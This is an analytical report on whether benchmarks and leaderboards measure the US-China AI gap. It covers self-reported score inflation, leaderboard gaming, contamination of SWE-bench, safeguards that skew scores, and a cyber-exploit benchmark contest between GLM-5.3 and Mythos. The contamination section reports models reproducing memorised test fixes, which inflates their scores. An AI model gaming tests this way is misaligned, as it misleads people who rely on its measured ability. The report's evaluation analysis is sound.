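Very hard tests have the opposite problem, because when both models fail nearly everything, a difference of a few passes produces a very large percentage gap. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data, tests models on the work of a tax adviser and counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of attempts, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.2%. Calculated in the same way as the 3%, the gap would be 88%, which is just as misleading.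 But the results suggest that models almost level on LiveBench can be far apart on long, exacting work.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into its Intelligence Index and runs them itself, so the results don't depend on developers' reports. It says the September index included tests of office work, command-line tasks, scientific programming, expert-level exam questions and factual recall. Several of these require a model to work through a long task, which is very different from answering a LiveBench question.

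In the weeks when Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on LiveBench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led this index with 58 points. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, reported a score of about 46 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest among open-weight models but about 20% below Claude's.

But the gap on this index has itself moved a great deal:

| Date in 2026 | Leading American model | Leading Chinese open-weight model | Gap in points |
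|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Claude Fable 5: 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3: 44 | 16 |
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro: about 46 | 12 |
| Late November | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

The fall between June and July was mostly or entirely a real change in the models available. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 in June and the same score a month later, which suggests that the scale had not moved. Moonshot AI had released a much better model than any from its Chinese rivals. Anyone writing that week could have cited this index, too, as evidence that the countries were almost level.

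The later widening is harder to interpret because Artificial Analysis changed the tests. In version 4.3, it moved to a newer edition of its command-line test and replaced a banking test with one that has private questions and covers automating business workflows. It described the changes as steps towards a planned version 5.

Changes like these can shift every score. When Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Artificial Analysis gave it 64.9 points. A week later, it scored 60 on version 4.1 of the index. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, while its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 47 in late November. K3.1 Pro is unlikely to be the weaker model, so the index had probably become considerably harder. A harder index can again show a gap between models that had similar scores near the top of an easier one.

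American models were also improving. Claude Fable 5.2 led the harder index with 65 points, a score that PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* also reports. Running July's models on November's tests would show how much of the widening came from new models and how much from new tests.

Tom's Hardware attributes some of the Chinese models' decline to newly added tests, such as Artificial Analysis's test of how often a model invents facts. But the index already included that test in June. Its weight or details may have changed since then, but its addition can't explain why the gap grew from 3 points in July to 18 in November.

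Indices can even disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that in May, CAISI's chart showed American models pulling away, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap. A gap that stays constant in points on one scale can widen on another.

### How much does the choice of source matter?

SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) used data on 447 models from three sources and found an American lead of between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the metric. Based on the data it had in March 2026, SPAR found that the gap had narrowed substantially since 2023, but concluded that the evidence doesn't support confident claims of either parity or a large lead.

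SPAR's range should be treated as preliminary because the data were sparse and SPAR published the results on a project website with no mention of a paper or peer review. Only 15 of the 291 benchmarks SPAR counted had the overlapping results it needed to check developers' scores against independent ones, and most combinations of model and benchmark had no result.

Percentages from different scales are also hard to compare. Arena's ratings, for example, have an arbitrary starting point, so part of the nearly fivefold variation may come from how people number the scale. The range from 1.4% to 6.8% shows that a reported percentage depends heavily on its source. The true gap need not lie within that range, because it isn't a well-defined percentage until someone specifies the tasks and the scale.

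### Can developers game the rankings?

Developers have a strong incentive to do well on a leaderboard that customers and investors watch. In 2025, critics said Meta had used specially tuned variants of its Llama 4 model to climb the Arena ranking and might have trained the model on test questions. Meta disputed the claims.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published that year by Singh and colleagues, argued that Arena's practices could distort its rankings. Two of its main objections, as summarised by Stanford HAI, were that some developers could test several private variants and choose which one to make public, and that some received more of Arena's data than others. The researchers showed that training on this kind of data improves a model's results on evaluations derived from Arena. A higher rating may therefore partly reflect training that suits the preferences of Arena's voters.

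Choosing the highest-rated of several variants can raise a model's rating even if they are all equally good. Suppose a company tests ten identical versions of a model, and each rating has a typical error of 10 points because the number of votes is limited. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, which is more than a third of the 39-point gap between the United States and China in March 2026. Votes cast after the release should correct this error, but they won't remove the advantage of a version chosen because voters liked its tone.

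Arena's operators rejected the accusation of unfairness, replying that every developer can submit models for testing and that a company isn't treated unfairly just because a competitor chooses to submit more. This reasonably answers the complaint about access, provided that the offer is equally practical for small developers. The statistical problem remains, because the highest of many results is biased upwards even when everyone can try as often as they like.

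These problems give little reason to think that Arena favours one country. American companies can tune their models for voters as easily as Chinese companies can, and the most prominent accusation was against an American company. But gaming makes small rating differences less trustworthy, whichever country is ahead. Many of the leading models' margins of error also overlap, according to Stanford HAI, and the top 15 models on Arena's text ranking were within about 46 points of one another in early 2026.

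### What are leaderboards good for?

Arena is good evidence of what people like in everyday use. Its visitors bring their own requests, don't know which company's model they are judging, and are numerous enough that no one person's taste matters much. If they prefer the best American model only 56% of the time, a typical user who switched to the best Chinese one might not notice much difference. This helps forecast which products people will choose. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the Bloomberg Intelligence report, made a forecast of this kind when he predicted that Chinese companies would gain more market share. He also cautioned that rankings shift and that a good position may be hard to turn into profit, The Straits Times reports.

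LiveBench is a reasonable check of whether a model can answer new questions that have definite answers. The Artificial Analysis index is useful for comparing models on the same date, because one organisation gives them all the same tests. Large and lasting differences on any of these leaderboards are informative, and so is the long rise of Chinese models since 2023. A fall in the gap from 6% to 3% is much weaker evidence that a country has caught up, especially if the best models were already close to the maximum score.

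Leaderboards can also help buyers judge whether a better model is worth its price. On Artificial Analysis's index for strategy and operations work, Claude Fable 5 was 12 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro in July, but it cost $3.48 per task, compared with $0.03 for the Chinese model. A company with thousands of routine reports to write could sensibly choose the cheaper model and still pay for the American one for work where a mistake could cost it millions.

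## How far can a laboratory's own scores be trusted?

Most laboratories seem to report their test results accurately, but the results they publish tend to make their models look better than they are. Independent evaluators who repeat the same tests get somewhat lower scores on average. When evaluators choose the tests themselves, they can find a much larger gap.

### How can an accurate score mislead?

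An accurate score can mislead in four ways. The laboratory may choose benchmarks on which its model does well, or test settings that favor the model. It may have trained the model on the test or on similar material. It may also compare its model's score with a rival's score that was obtained under different conditions.

Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. Of the 35 benchmarks it published, 12 tested agents, 12 vision, 8 coding, and 3 knowledge and reasoning. scaling01 pointed out that none covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and none was a serious mathematics test. Epoch AI then ran K3 on FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics, and K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model that was seven months old. scaling01 concluded that K3 was comparable with American frontier models at coding, but that Moonshot's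 results couldn't show it was better overall.

A developer can also change which models it compares its own with from one test to the next. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), DeepSeek's technical report on the model of that name, claims that the model surpassed Anthropic's Opus 5 on a coding benchmark, by 74.2% to 74.0%. Even on a test with 1,000 tasks, chance could move scores like these by almost 3 points. On a security benchmark, where DeepSeek's model scored 62.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.3%, the report claims a new record among open models.

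Laboratories have just as much choice over test settings. They can ask a model each question once, or ask it 32 times and submit the most common answer, which usually raises the score. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* explains that in some older reports, some models reasoned step by step before answering and others didn't. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes two different prompts for mathematics. The standard prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the one for V4 Pro at its highest setting also asked for a rigorous proof. Developers have good reason to tailor settings to their own models, since they know how to get the best work out of them, but the comparison is fair only if they take as much care with their rivals' models.

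Not all of DeepSeek's choices favoured its own model. *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai, lists V4 Pro's reported score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, as 67.9%. DeepSeek knew of complaints about faults in the benchmark, and the model had scored about 72% on a verified subset, but DeepSeek reported the score on the original version for consistency.

Many developers copy their rivals' scores. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 took at least some comparison scores from other reports. Developers re-ran the rival models under a single set-up for only eight of the reports, and only eight included any third-party test. These counts are provisional, because language models coded the reports and no human has checked the coding. Copying is sometimes the only way to include a rival's score. DeepSeek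 re-ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on its long-document tests but left out GPT-5.4, because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of its requests.

Combining scores from different sources can hide a gap between models. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in published software, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and CAISI measured 81% for GPT-5.5. Those figures make the models look nearly tied, but CAISI measured only 74% for V4 Pro. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, harness and token budget. Both V4 Pro scores may therefore be correct, but only the 74% is comparable with CAISI's 81% for GPT-5.5.

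### How much higher are self-reported scores?

*Close, But How Close?*, the SPAR Research project that put the American lead between 1.4% and 6.8%, also compared developers' scores with independent ones. In 194 usable cases where a developer and an independent evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' scores were higher by an average of 5.0 percentage points (95% interval: 3.51 to 6.55).

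According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on that benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. At that pace, a model with a score 5 points too high would look five months more advanced than it was.

The typical difference is probably smaller than the average of 5 points, because a few very large differences raise the average. SPAR's *How We Built This* cites a Xiaomi model that scored 83.7% on GPQA-Diamond in the developer's test and 83.5% in an independent one. SPAR calls this 0.2-point difference typical, which is hard to reconcile with the 5-point average.

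Errors in independent tests also account for some of the difference. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different hosting companies and found that some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. It also found that hosts served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones. An evaluator who misses such faults will score the model too low and make its developer seem to have exaggerated. Chinese models are more exposed to this problem because most are open-weight and evaluators often use them through outside hosts.

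On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, developers' scores are close to those from an independent check. Epoch AI tested one model from each of eight developers (five American, two Chinese and one French) and found no statistically significant differences between its results and the published scores. The French company, Mistral, had published no score, so Epoch used a third party's. The other seven developers' scores were about 1 point higher than Epoch's on average. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with few settings to adjust, and differences are likely to be larger on tests where a model uses tools over many steps.

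### Do Chinese laboratories exaggerate more than American ones?

SPAR found no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories in how much they exaggerated their scores, with a p-value of 0.29. If both groups exaggerated equally, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one in about 29% of such studies. In *About This Project*, Donahue (2026), who ran the project as a SPAR fellow, gives a p-value of 0.13 from a test that compares ranks. Both p-values are well above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

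These results don't show that the two groups are equally reliable, because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference. SPAR's published interval gives a rough idea of how large a difference the study could have missed. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.8 points for the overall average. If half the pairs came from each country, the standard error of the difference between countries would be twice that, about 1.6 points. A p-value of 0.29 would then correspond to an observed difference of about 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.7.

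One country's laboratories could therefore be exaggerating by almost 5 points more than the other's, about as much as the average exaggeration. The uncertainty would be larger if the pairs were split unevenly or if many came from the same few models. SPAR is right that its data don't support the view that Chinese laboratories are uniquely untrustworthy, but the data don't rule out a difference large enough to matter.

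The 194 pairs may also be unrepresentative. A pair exists only if a developer published a score and an independent evaluator ran the same test, which happened often enough for only 15 benchmarks. If a developer leaves out a benchmark because its model did badly, that benchmark never enters the data. Training on the test doesn't show up either, because it raises both scores in a pair. The 5 points probably reflect mainly differences in settings.

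SPAR acknowledges most of these limits. It used AI models to match names across its sources and, where details were missing, to judge whether test conditions were comparable. It also identified 27 problems in its own methods, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models. Its data end in March 2026, a month before DeepSeek released V4 Pro.

### Was DeepSeek V4 Pro two months behind or eight?

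The choice of benchmarks, which SPAR's method can't detect, made a large difference for V4 Pro. On CAISI's suite, V4 Pro lagged by eight months. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, according to CAISI, it was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have misstated its results. It reported 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond, and CAISI got 90%. CAISI repeated that test to check that it had set the model up properly, but the match is also evidence that DeepSeek reported its score honestly. A match on one benchmark doesn't show that the other scores were accurate, but the widest gaps appeared on three benchmarks that weren't in DeepSeek's report, which points to a selective choice of benchmarks more than to misstated scores.

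The selection may not have been deliberate. CAISI built two of those three benchmarks and keeps one of them, PortBench, private. The ARC Prize Foundation restricts access to the tasks in the third. DeepSeek also published results that made V4 Pro look weak. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, V4 Pro scored 57.9%, compared with 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag was also longer than two months. The company reported that V4 Pro outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concluded that the model trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". DeepSeek's estimate therefore differs from CAISI's by two to five months, not the six that CAISI's comparison implies.

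CAISI's presentation also made the contrast look sharper. Its chart shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose alongside only those benchmarks from CAISI's own suite on which V4 Pro lagged. The eight-month estimate doesn't have this problem, because it uses the full suite, which CAISI had fixed in advance.

### How do contamination and faulty tests affect the comparison?

SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to contamination because its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source projects whose bugs and fixes are public. OpenAI, which released the benchmark in 2024, checked whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had seen the tasks in training by having GPT-5 question each model for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identification number.

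OpenAI also found that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and judged at least 59.4% of them to be flawed, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. A model that solved all the tasks except the flawed ones would score about 84%, only 3 points above the best score at the time.

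Contamination matters more when tests are faulty, because a model that has seen the original fix can supply details the task doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth about 6 points, close to the 7-point gap CAISI measured between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro on this benchmark.

The table below gives an invented example in which 80 of 500 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. The leader solves 95% of the sound tasks and the follower 85%, so the real gap is 10 points throughout.

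| Which model has seen fixes to 40 of the faulty tasks? | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79.8% | 71.4% | 8.4 |
| The follower | 79.8% | 79.4% | 0.4 |
| The leader | 87.8% | 71.4% | 16.4 |

OpenAI's audit can't show whether contamination favours one country, because all three models it tested for contamination were American. CAISI's results offer a weak check. If V4 Pro had benefited unusually from training on public coding tasks, it should do worse on the private PortBench than an American model with a similar score on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, while V4 Pro scored 74% and 44%. This comparison of two models gives no sign that the Chinese one was more contaminated, although both may have been.

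OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found much less contamination. It later retracted that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, and others are so lax that incomplete fixes pass. Lax tests probably make the gap look smaller, because the weaker model leaves more fixes incomplete and so benefits more.

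Scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen higher than its sound tasks could explain. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the 731 public tasks to be broken. For 9.4% of the 731, their most common complaint was that the tests were too lax. A model that passed only the sound tasks and those with lax tests would score about 75%. The best models had reached 80.3%, so they must also have passed some tasks with unstated or misleading requirements. They may have inferred those requirements from the surrounding code, or the original fix may have been in their training data.

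Independent testing doesn't solve this problem if the evaluator uses the same faulty benchmark. CAISI still included SWE-bench Verified in its suite in May, more than two months after OpenAI's audit. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Who benefits from saying that the gap has closed?

A company that is behind can attract customers, investors and staff by claiming to have caught up, so a claim of parity needs more checking than an admission that it is still behind. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* describes DeepSeek's admission that V4 Pro was behind as unusual for a model release, because companies usually stress the comparisons they win. The admission is good evidence that V4 Pro was at least a few months behind, but weaker evidence that the lag was no more than six months, since DeepSeek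 still had an interest in making it look short.

Leading companies benefit from stressing their lead when they sell a model, but in policy debates they may benefit from stressing how close their rivals are. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's, and that they have limited time to set the terms of the competition. A narrow lead makes this argument more urgent, and policies that keep America ahead would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors. Anthropic may sincerely believe the argument, but it isn't a neutral judge of the gap.

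Government evaluators can have interests as well. The Decoder suggests that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. But it isn't obvious which result would serve that agenda, because people cite a narrow gap as an argument both for and against chip controls.

Almost any result suits someone, so asking how much of it outsiders can check is more useful than asking whom it suits. DeepSeek published V4 Pro's weights, so others can repeat many of its tests. PortBench's tasks are private, so outsiders without access to them can't repeat the test and have to trust CAISI's figure.

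### What are self-reported scores good for?

Self-reported scores help separate strong models from weak ones. LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* compares developers' coding scores with independent results and user votes for 49 models and finds a correlation of 0.79. LLM Stats is a commercial site, so its method deserves some caution. A correlation like this is also weak evidence about models only a few points apart, as the leading American and Chinese ones often are.

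A laboratory's own scores can also show how much it has improved, provided that both models' scores come from the same report. DeepSeek gave V4 Pro a competitive programming rating of 3,206 in April and 3,348 in its September report on V4.1 Flash. The April version was a preview, so the model may have changed, or DeepSeek may have changed the test. The September report rated V4.1 Flash at 3,471, a gain of 123 points over V4 Pro. Using V4 Pro's April rating instead would make the gain 265 points, more than twice as large.

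A developer's results are especially informative when its own model loses. DeepSeek had no reason to invent an 18-point deficit in factual recall, so readers can be fairly confident that V4 Pro was well behind there. A narrow win on a test that the developer itself chose and ran is much weaker evidence.

Comparisons between countries should separate independently verified scores from unverified ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) does this for India by rating independent verification separately from participation in benchmarks. The Indian developer Sarvam reports results across many subjects, while the few results published for the Indian model Param2 mostly concern Indian languages. Without the separate rating, a developer could look more advanced simply because it had published more scores.

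Independent evaluators can also use self-reports to decide what to check first. Because DeepSeek released V4 Pro's weights along with its scores, CAISI could run the model on cloud-based chips and publish its own results within about a week.

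## What happens when one model is tested with its safeguards on and another with them off?

A model tested with its safeguards on can look weaker than an equally capable model tested without them, because many tests count a refusal as a failure. Such comparisons tend to understate the American lead, since the best American models usually have heavier safeguards than their Chinese rivals. The problem is worst in cybersecurity, the subject of a widely repeated August 2026 claim that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had outscored Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

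### How do safeguards change a score?

Developers can train a model to refuse requests, and they can also add filters that check each request before the main model sees it. These filters are usually smaller models called classifiers. Some developers send blocked requests to a less capable model, known as a fallback, which answers instead.

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. Filters and fallbacks run on the developer's servers, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware doesn't have them unless they add them.

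Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same Anthropic model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with filters on subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If a filter flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic lifts the relevant filters for Mythos 5 and gives it only to vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend critical software.

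The score of a guarded model depends on how many tasks its safeguards block and what happens to those tasks:

score = (1 − b) × s + b × f

Here b is the share of tasks the safeguards block, s is the model's success rate on the remaining tasks, and f is the success rate on the blocked ones. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, f is zero. If a fallback model answers, f is that model's success rate.

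Suppose two models could each solve 80% of any set of tasks, but one has safeguards that block 30% of the tasks in a test. If refusals count as failures, the guarded model scores 56%. If the blocked tasks instead go to a fallback that solves 60% of them, it scores 74%. Both scores are below the other model's 80%, even though the two models are equally capable.

The testing company Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* in *The Batch*. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. It scored 55.6% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. CAISI measured the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on the same benchmark, so Fable 5 was either about 2 points ahead of it or about 36 points behind, depending on how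 the evaluator treated refusals.

On Vals AI's overall index, the same choice changed Fable 5's score by only 0.2 points. A general index can therefore look unaffected while the results in one field are meaningless.

### What does "with fallback" mean?

Artificial Analysis labels a score "with fallback" when another model answered the requests that the safeguards flagged. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the substitutes were Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which produced about 4% of the text in the Intelligence Index tests. The score therefore measures the product that customers use, which combines several models.

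Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on roughly 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis reported at the time that Opus 4.8 took over on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of office work.

Fallbacks on 8% of tasks have little effect on an overall score. If Fable 5 would have scored 10 points higher than Opus 4.8 on those tasks, answering them itself would have raised its average by less than a point. In cybersecurity, however, Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question. A cyber score "with fallback" is therefore almost entirely a score for Opus 4.8, even if it is reported under Fable 5's name.

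Evaluators can miss the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work, it happens automatically and appears in a separate log, not in the answer. An evaluator who doesn't search the logs may credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports the two models' results separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 had taken over.

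Safeguards can also prevent a test. Anthropic requires all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private puzzles on those terms. Evaluators can run a downloaded Chinese model without its developer keeping their prompts, so American models can end up with fewer results on the held-out tests that are hardest to game.

CAISI avoided most of these problems by arranging for American developers to turn off their filters. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, it left every model's trained refusals in place, including those of the Chinese models. Any remaining bias probably favoured China, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. Most outside evaluators can't get this access and have to test American models with the filters on.

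### Did GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Baptista and Chen (2026), reporting for Reuters, compared this with the 83.8% that Z.ai gave for Mythos 5 and noted that nobody had independently verified the results.

*CyberGym* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 1,507 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. A model receives a program with a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. Finding an unknown flaw is a different task. In a separate search for unknown flaws, the benchmark's designers had to sort through 759 crashes to confirm nine, according to *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), an article from the Italian software company noze.

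A model's CyberGym score depends heavily on how much information the model is given. The benchmark has four levels, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of tasks at the level with the least information and 17.1% at the level with the most. Z.ai didn't state the level in its notes on its test. It was probably the second-lowest, because the benchmark's public leaderboard uses that level and Z.ai had submitted its earlier models at it.

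Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, published with the model's weights, includes three cyber benchmarks. ExploitBench and ExploitGym require models to turn a flaw into a working attack, which is much harder than triggering the flaw.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
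| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Reuters identifies the American model that scored 83.8% as Mythos 5, but Z.ai's own table lists it as Fable 5 "with fallback". This matters because, if the table's heading were right, Z.ai would have compared its model with one whose safeguards passed nearly all the work to Opus 4.8.

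The column heading is almost certainly wrong for these rows. Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its filters detect them effectively. Z.ai's table gives Opus 4.8 78.1% on CyberGym, nearly 6 points below the disputed score. That gap is about twice the 95% margin of error on the difference. The gap is larger on ExploitBench, where CAISI measured Opus 4.8 at 38.1%, about half the 78.0% in the column. Scores this high must have come from Mythos 5, which is the model with its cyber filters off.

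Z.ai is very unlikely to have run that test. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* states that independent evaluators couldn't test it. Z.ai's notes on CyberGym and ExploitBench describe its settings only for GLM-5.3. For ExploitGym, noze points out that Z.ai lists three models it ran, all Chinese. The Mythos 5 scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench most likely come from Anthropic, whose system card covers both tests.

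The comparison was therefore probably fair as far as safeguards go, since filters didn't limit either model. But two companies ran the tests, possibly under different conditions. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 inside Anthropic's Claude Code with no time limit on CyberGym tasks. It also hid the software's revision history and restricted internet access so the model couldn't look up the answers. A small difference in any of these settings could change a score by more than the 0.7-point lead.

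### Is a lead of 0.7 points meaningful?

A 0.7-point lead on 1,507 tasks means solving about 10 or 11 more of them, which would be too few to show which model is better even if both had been tested under identical conditions.

The usual measure of chance variation in a percentage is its standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

On 1,507 tasks, GLM-5.3's score of 84.5% has a standard error of 0.93 points, and the 83.8% score has a standard error of 0.95 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is 1.3 points, so GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 points is only about half a standard error. The 95% interval for the difference runs from GLM-5.3 being 1.9 points worse to 3.3 points better.

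Because both models attempted the same tasks, they can be compared more precisely by counting the tasks on which only one succeeded. A net advantage of about 10 tasks would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only if the models' results differed on fewer than about 29 of the 1,507 tasks. Each model failed around 240, so they would need to have failed almost exactly the same ones, which is unlikely for two models from different companies.

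These calculations probably understate the uncertainty. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 only once, and CyberGym averages eight tasks per software project. A model that handles one project's code well may solve several of its tasks, so the 1,507 tasks provide less information than 1,507 unrelated ones would.

CyberGym scores also no longer clearly separated the strongest models. In Z.ai's table, an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.3%, so four models from four companies were within 1.2 points of one another. Epoch AI found the same problem in comparisons of Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks used were close to saturated and could hide Mythos Preview's large advantage in developing exploits.

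GLM-5.3's score is still an achievement. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 had scored 23.5% on the public leaderboard and GLM-5.1 had scored 68.7%, so the company's models had gone from failing most of these tasks to solving nearly as many as any model had. The results support a claim that GLM-5.3 had reached the leading group on CyberGym, but not that it had passed Mythos 5.

### What did the harder tests show?

By Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3 was well behind on the two harder tests. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by 23.6 points. The test is small, but this gap is more than twice its standard error even on the pessimistic assumption that each task is scored all or nothing.

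In six hours, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks (15%) and Mythos 5 solved 247 (28%). That gap is about seven times its standard error. The hours are calculated from each model's typical speed rather than timed, and Z.ai didn't run the American models itself. But differences in conditions would have to be very large to explain why Mythos 5 solved almost twice as many tasks.

The results of the three tests are more consistent than they seem. Triggering a known flaw is an early step in an attack, and the best models had nearly all mastered it. Turning the flaw into control of a computer takes many more steps, and Mythos 5 was much more reliable at those. GLM-5.3 also improved on its predecessor much more in the harder tests. Its score rose by 7 points on CyberGym but more than doubled on ExploitBench.

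Readers can check a self-reported score by comparing other scores in the same table with independent measurements. Z.ai's table gives GLM-5.2 24.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 32.2%. In their joint test of Kimi K3 in July, UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% and 32% for the same two models. If Z.ai tested both models itself, its set-up must have been close to the institutes', which makes its 54.4% for GLM-5.3 more believable.

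Z.ai may have copied the two scores, which weakens this check. The joint results came out three weeks before Z.ai's announcement, and its notes mention running only GLM-5.3 on this benchmark. If Z.ai did copy the scores, they would match exactly, however it runs its own tests. CAISI's results also vary with the set-up. Its separate report on GLM-5.2, also from July, gave that model 21.4%.

To score the test, Z.ai combined three rounds and credited GLM-5.3 with a stage of an attack if the model reached it in any of them. Z.ai says this follows the benchmark's official settings. But if the American scores came from a single round, the real gap is wider than 23.6 points.

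### What did later tests of GLM-5.3 find?

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, so others could test the model themselves. Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench and counted only complete attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

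However, Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, and Mythos 5 replaced it in June. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* gives the 14% as the score for "Mythos", so readers could think GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Anthropic's best model, when it had nearly matched that model's predecessor.

Anthropic's result supports Z.ai's 54.4% better than the match with the institutes' scores does. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench with partial credit, slightly above Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. Two rival companies, using different scoring rules, therefore both put GLM-5.3 just below Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because a strong Chinese open-weight model helps its case that such models are dangerous. But Z.ai's figure came first, and Anthropic had no reason to help a competitor confirm it.

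The comparison also suggests that the 78.0% for Mythos 5 may be too high. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as exploit development, yet 78.0% is 21 points above CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. Some of that difference may come from more favourable test conditions. If so, GLM-5.3 was closer to Mythos 5 than Z.ai's table suggests.

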